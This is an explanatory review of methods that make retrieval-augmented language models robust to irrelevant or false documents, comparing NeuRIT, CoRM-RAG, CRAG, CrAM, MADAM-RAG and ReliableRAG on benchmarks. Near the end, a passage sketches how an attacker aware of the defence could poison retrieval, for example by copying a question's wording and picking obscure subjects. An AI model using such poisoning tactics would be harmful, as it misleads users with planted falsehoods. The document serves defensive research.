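Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Robustness Live?*, returned to irrelevant documents with a method called NeuRIT. It first estimates how much each neuron, a single unit in the network, contributes to the answer when the document is relevant and when it is irrelevant. It keeps 100 neurons for each case and 30 that matter in both, then trains the model in two stages:

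1. It changes only the neurons linked to irrelevant documents, teaching the model to stop without writing anything when the documents are useless.
2. It changes all three groups and the three layers where the irrelevant and shared neurons are most concentrated. The model learns from summaries, written by another model, that keep only the relevant parts of mixed documents.

On seven question sets, NeuRIT raised Llama-3-8B's average accuracy from 60.1% to 66.3%. The best earlier training method tested reached 64.2%. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 79.2% to 86.7% when the retrieved documents contained the answer and from 20.4% to 25.8% when they didn't. So the training helped the model both use good documents and resist useless ones.

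On five of the question sets, the model scored 61.2% after the first stage alone, slightly below the untrained model's 62.1%, apparently because it had learned to ignore useful evidence too. Adding the second stage raised the score to 68.5%. However, a false page that directly answers the question would look like relevant evidence, so the second stage might well teach the model to extract the false answer. Lee and colleagues didn't test this.

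They re-tested the published RetRobust model, which averaged 56.1%, while the chat version of Llama-2-13B scored 59.9% without robustness training. RetRobust did worse even on Natural Questions, the source of its training questions. This isn't a clean replication, because the two models had different starting points and RetRobust was trained on a different prompt format. But Fang and colleagues retrained a model using the RetRobust method and found only a modest benefit, so the original gains may depend on the test closely resembling the training.

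### Training the ranker on mistaken questions

A user's question can also introduce a falsehood. Someone who asks how shark cartilage stops tumours will probably retrieve pages that assume it does. In *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) address this with CoRM-RAG, which trains the program that ranks documents but not the model that answers. They call the approach counterfactual risk minimisation, where "counterfactual" refers to the question, and they don't plant any false documents.

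A language model first rewrites each training question in five ways. Some versions contain a false assumption, such as "As the shortest peak in the entire Himalayan range, how tall is Mount Everest?" Others add an irrelevant sentence. A "teacher" model then answers all five versions with each candidate document, which gives the document a score:

s = (versions answered correctly with the document) ÷ 5

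A document that leads to four right answers scores 0.8. The ranker learns to predict this score from one version of the question and the document. One part of its loss rewards ranking high-scoring documents above low-scoring ones, and the other penalises errors in the predicted score.

The next table shows accuracy on Natural Questions and on rewritten versions of its questions, with an 8-billion-parameter model writing the answers.

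| Ranker | Original questions | Rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.1% | 40.9% |
| Trained on the rewritten questions, one document at a time | 54.3% | 48.0% |
| CoRM-RAG | 53.9% | 52.6% |

CoRM-RAG gained 11.7 points over the standard ranker on the rewritten questions and also gained 7.8 points on the originals. Its ranker raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the rewritten questions from 46.9% to 53.2%, even though it wasn't trained with GPT-4o.

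The system can also decline to answer when even the best document has a low predicted score. Answering only the more promising half of the rewritten questions raised accuracy from 52.6% to 78.0%. For every 100 questions, this reduces wrong answers from about 47 to 11, but it also reduces right answers from about 53 to 39.

### Relevant but false

The simplest filters remove documents that don't help. For models that a developer can't retrain, the RetRobust paper proposed asking a second, small model whether the passage supports the answer. If it doesn't, the system uses the answer the main model gives without the passage. This stopped retrieval from lowering accuracy but also lost some of retrieval's benefits. The researchers examined useful passages that the filter had scored low and found that the small model had made a mistake in about half the cases. In some of the others, the main model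 had correctly combined the passage with its own knowledge.

Yan, Gu and colleagues introduced Corrective RAG (CRAG) in 2024 to handle failed retrieval. A small evaluator scores how relevant each document is to the question. If at least one document scores high, CRAG splits the documents into short strips and keeps the relevant ones. If all score low, it discards them and searches the web. If the scores are in between, it uses both the relevant strips and web results. On PopQA, CRAG raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 59.8%, from 52.8% with ordinary RAG.

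Neither filter is designed to catch a false document. A page that clearly states the wrong answer is relevant to the question and fully supports that answer, so it should pass both checks. A web search may help by finding other pages, but CRAG would not start one if the false page scored well.

### Three documents, one of them false

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, give an example that shows how other methods try to judge truth. The question is which cartoon character, created in 1934, the University of Oregon was allowed to use after Leo Harris made a handshake deal with Walt Disney. The system has three documents:

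- **Document 1** says that the deal let the university base its mascot on Donald Duck.
- **Document 2** says that Disney's studio created Donald Duck in 1934.
- **Document 3**, which is false, says that the deal was for Mickey Mouse and that Donald Duck is a popular misconception.

CrAM, short for Credibility-Aware Attention Modification, gives less weight to text from documents with low credibility scores. It does this by changing the model's attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs different parts of the prompt. As a simplified example, suppose the three documents receive 30%, 20% and 50% of a model's attention. If CrAM cuts document 3's weight to a tenth, the weights become 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05, or about 55%, 36% and 9% after rescaling. The false claim is still in the prompt but has much less influence.

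*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces MADAM-RAG, which uses a debate instead of credibility scores. The method assigns a separate copy of the model to each document. Here, the first two copies would probably answer Donald Duck and the third Mickey Mouse. Another copy combines their answers and explains its choice, and the others can revise their answers over several rounds. Like RobustRAG, MADAM-RAG prevents a false document from affecting how the model reads the others, but it replaces the fixed vote with a discussion that has no certificate.

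A discussion is useful when a question has more than one right answer. If someone asks when Michael Jordan was born, 1963 is right for the basketball player and 1956 for the computer scientist, and a majority vote would discard one of them. The same paper's RAMDocs benchmark mixes such ambiguous questions with false and irrelevant documents. With ordinary RAG, Llama-3.3-70B got only 32.6% of the questions fully right. On FaithEval problems that require a system to suppress misinformation, MADAM-RAG improved on ordinary RAG by up to 15.8 points. It still had trouble when the evidence was uneven, for example when more documents supported one answer than another.

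ReliableRAG judges individual statements, since a mostly false document can contain true ones. It works as follows:

1. A model splits each document into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Donald Duck, creation year, 1934).
2. An evaluator model scores the credibility of each statement from 0 to 10, using what it already knows.
3. The system ranks the statements by a mixture of their similarity to the question and their credibility.
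4. A model picks the statement that best helps to answer the question, or stops if it has enough information.
5. The system adds the chosen statement to the question and ranks the remaining ones again. It builds several such chains in parallel and keeps those in which the model's choices had the highest combined probability.
6. The answering model receives either the chosen statements or the documents they came from.

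The ranking in step 3 uses the formula

reliability = 0.4 × similarity + 0.6 × credibility

Suppose the statement about the Donald Duck deal has a similarity of 0.80 and the false statement about Mickey Mouse has 0.85 (both numbers are invented). Their credibility scores are 10 and 1, which we divide by 10 to put them on the same scale as similarity. The true statement then gets 0.32 + 0.60 = 0.92 and the false one 0.34 + 0.06 = 0.40. In the published example, the system chose the statement about the deal first, then the one giving 1934 as Donald Duck's creation year, and answered correctly.

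But the researchers had supplied those credibility scores. An evaluator with no knowledge of Leo Harris might give the true statement 5 and the false one 8. The totals would then be 0.62 and 0.82, and the false statement would rank first.

### Given and estimated credibility

To measure how much this matters, Jiang and colleagues took 1,000 multi-step questions from each of three datasets and added one machine-written false document to each question. In the "given" setting, every true document had a credibility score of 10 and every false one a score of 1, which in effect labeled the documents as true or false for the system. In the "estimated" setting, the model GLM-4-Flash assigned the scores.

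Adding a false document lowered ordinary RAG's score with Llama-3-8B from 49.9% to 19.3% on HotpotQA and from 23.5% to 12.5% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The table shows how much of this loss each method recovered.

| Method | HotpotQA, given | HotpotQA, estimated | 2Wiki, given | 2Wiki, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility scores in the prompt | 48.4% | 38.5% | 30.7% | 23.4% |
| CrAM | 50.8% | 33.4% | 20.0% | 19.2% |
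| Deleting documents with low scores | – | 38.6% | – | 23.4% |
| ReliableRAG, statements | 53.4% | 40.3% | 45.4% | 29.9% |
| ReliableRAG, source documents | 55.1% | 32.3% | 43.7% | 23.6% |

The "given" columns are weak evidence that a system can resist falsehood, because a system that knows which document is false can delete it. Doing so would bring ordinary RAG back to 49.9% and 23.5%. ReliableRAG's large lead over those figures on 2WikiMultiHopQA must come mostly from organising the evidence well for multi-step questions.

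The estimated scores are a fairer test. ReliableRAG's statement version beat simple deletion by 1.7 to 9.4 points across all three datasets and all three answering models. The version that passes on whole source documents often did no better than deletion, perhaps because a document selected for one true statement may also contain false ones. CrAM did worse than deletion in seven of the nine comparisons, the same in one and better in one.

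The "given" setting also makes the paper's comparison with specially trained models unfair, because only ReliableRAG had the labels. Knowledgeable-R1, trained by reinforcement learning to resist misleading context, scored 26.8% on HotpotQA with a false document present. ReliableRAG scored 54.5% or more with a model of the same family and size.

A simpler version of ReliableRAG, which passes on the 20 highest-ranked statements without building chains, shows the effect of better credibility scores most clearly.

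| Source of the credibility scores | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 29.5% | 23.7% | 13.4% |
| GLM-4-Flash | 34.4% | 23.7% | 15.7% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 38.4% | 27.4% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 41.3% | 30.1% | 20.4% |
| Given | 47.5% | 30.8% | 22.8% |

On HotpotQA, the best evaluator produced more than twice the gain of the weakest, although Jiang and colleagues call the differences between the evaluators relatively small. Scoring with GLM-4-Flash added little in the full system. It raised the statement version's result from 37.8% to 40.3% on HotpotQA and lowered it from 30.1% to 29.9% on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

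GLM-4-Flash distinguished true documents from false ones fairly well, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.67 on individual statements, but this may not be evidence against scoring statements. The test treated every statement from a false document as false, so it penalized evaluators for correctly giving a high score to a true sentence in a false document.

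The paper doesn't compare ReliableRAG with ordinary RAG when all the documents are true, so it's unknown how much, if at all, the method reduces performance in that case.

### More falsehoods and new ones

Jiang and colleagues raised the number of false documents per question to three, all supporting the same wrong answer. With estimated scores, CrAM and simple deletion lost a lot of accuracy, while ReliableRAG lost much less, and its statement version was nearly stable on MuSiQue. With given scores, ReliableRAG's source-document version improved slightly on HotpotQA as false documents were added. The researchers suggest that ReliableRAG found useful true statements in the false documents. This is possible, but adding false documents is a weak test when each one is already labeled.

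Protection against one kind of falsehood may not extend to another. CoRM-RAG's accuracy on questions with a false assumption about a person or thing fell from 50.2% to 45.4% when Liu, Yan and colleagues left such questions out of its training. Leaving out questions with a false claim about the topic's history or size lowered accuracy on that kind from 53.5% to 45.2%. The two kinds are quite similar, so a larger change, such as from swapped names to slanted Reddit posts, could easily lower accuracy more.

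The benefits may also shrink as models improve, as *On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training* (2025) argues. It counts RAAT among the complex methods. Fang and colleagues' own tests of models without robustness training support this. Adding a false passage lowered Llama-2-7B's score by 13.4 points, Llama-2-70B's by 8.3 and GPT-3.5's by 5.9, so the stronger models had less to gain from training. NeuRIT's results are less clear. It added 2.6 points for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 6.2 for Llama-3-8B, but only 1.5 for Mistral-7B. None of RetRobust, RAAT and NeuRIT was used to train a model with more than 14 billion parameters, so their value for current flagship models is unknown.

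None of these training or scoring experiments tests an attacker who knows the defence, which would be harder to resist. In ReliableRAG, GLM-4-Flash both wrote the false documents and estimated their credibility, but it wrote them to mislead the answering model, not to earn a high score. Against ReliableRAG, an attacker could copy the question's wording to increase similarity and choose an obscure subject on which the evaluator has no knowledge. Against RAAT, the attacker could write a consistent passage instead of swapping one name. RobustRAG's certificates cover such attackers, provided they control few enough passages.

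### The cost of excess scepticism

A filter that relies on a model's memory will also reject true news. Enrique Lores became PayPal's chief executive in March 2026. An evaluator trained before then might give the statement (PayPal, chief executive, Enrique Lores) a credibility score of 2 and the outdated statement naming Alex Chriss a 10. If both have a similarity of 0.8, ReliableRAG's formula, which correctly rejected the Mickey Mouse example, gives the true statement 0.32 + 0.12 = 0.44 and the outdated one 0.92.

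A better evaluator wouldn't necessarily help. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B probably did well because it knew more of the Wikipedia facts behind the questions, but that knowledge can't include events after its training. A model that has memorized more facts might even be more likely to reject the update.

As with the token-probability correction, the damage depends on how often the document is right when it contradicts the model's memory. A filter that can detect only the contradiction rejects true and false contradicting documents at the same rate, so it blocks more corrections than falsehoods whenever more than half of those documents are true. In Astute RAG's test with Google results, the documents were right in 52.6% of their conflicts with Claude's memory, so such a filter would have blocked slightly more corrections than falsehoods. Documents about recent news should be right in a far higher share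 of conflicts.

The training and filtering experiments described here don't measure how often a method rejects true updates, because none of them was built around facts that changed after the model's training. A method could reject every update and still do well on them. A useful test would pair each false document with a true update that contradicts the model's memory just as strongly, and report how often the system accepts each.

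A document's publication date and publisher could help a filter tell an update from an error. ReliableRAG's evaluator uses neither, since it scores only the subject, relation and object of each statement. But an attacker can put a recent date on a false page or imitate a trusted site, so a filter that used these signals would also have to verify them.
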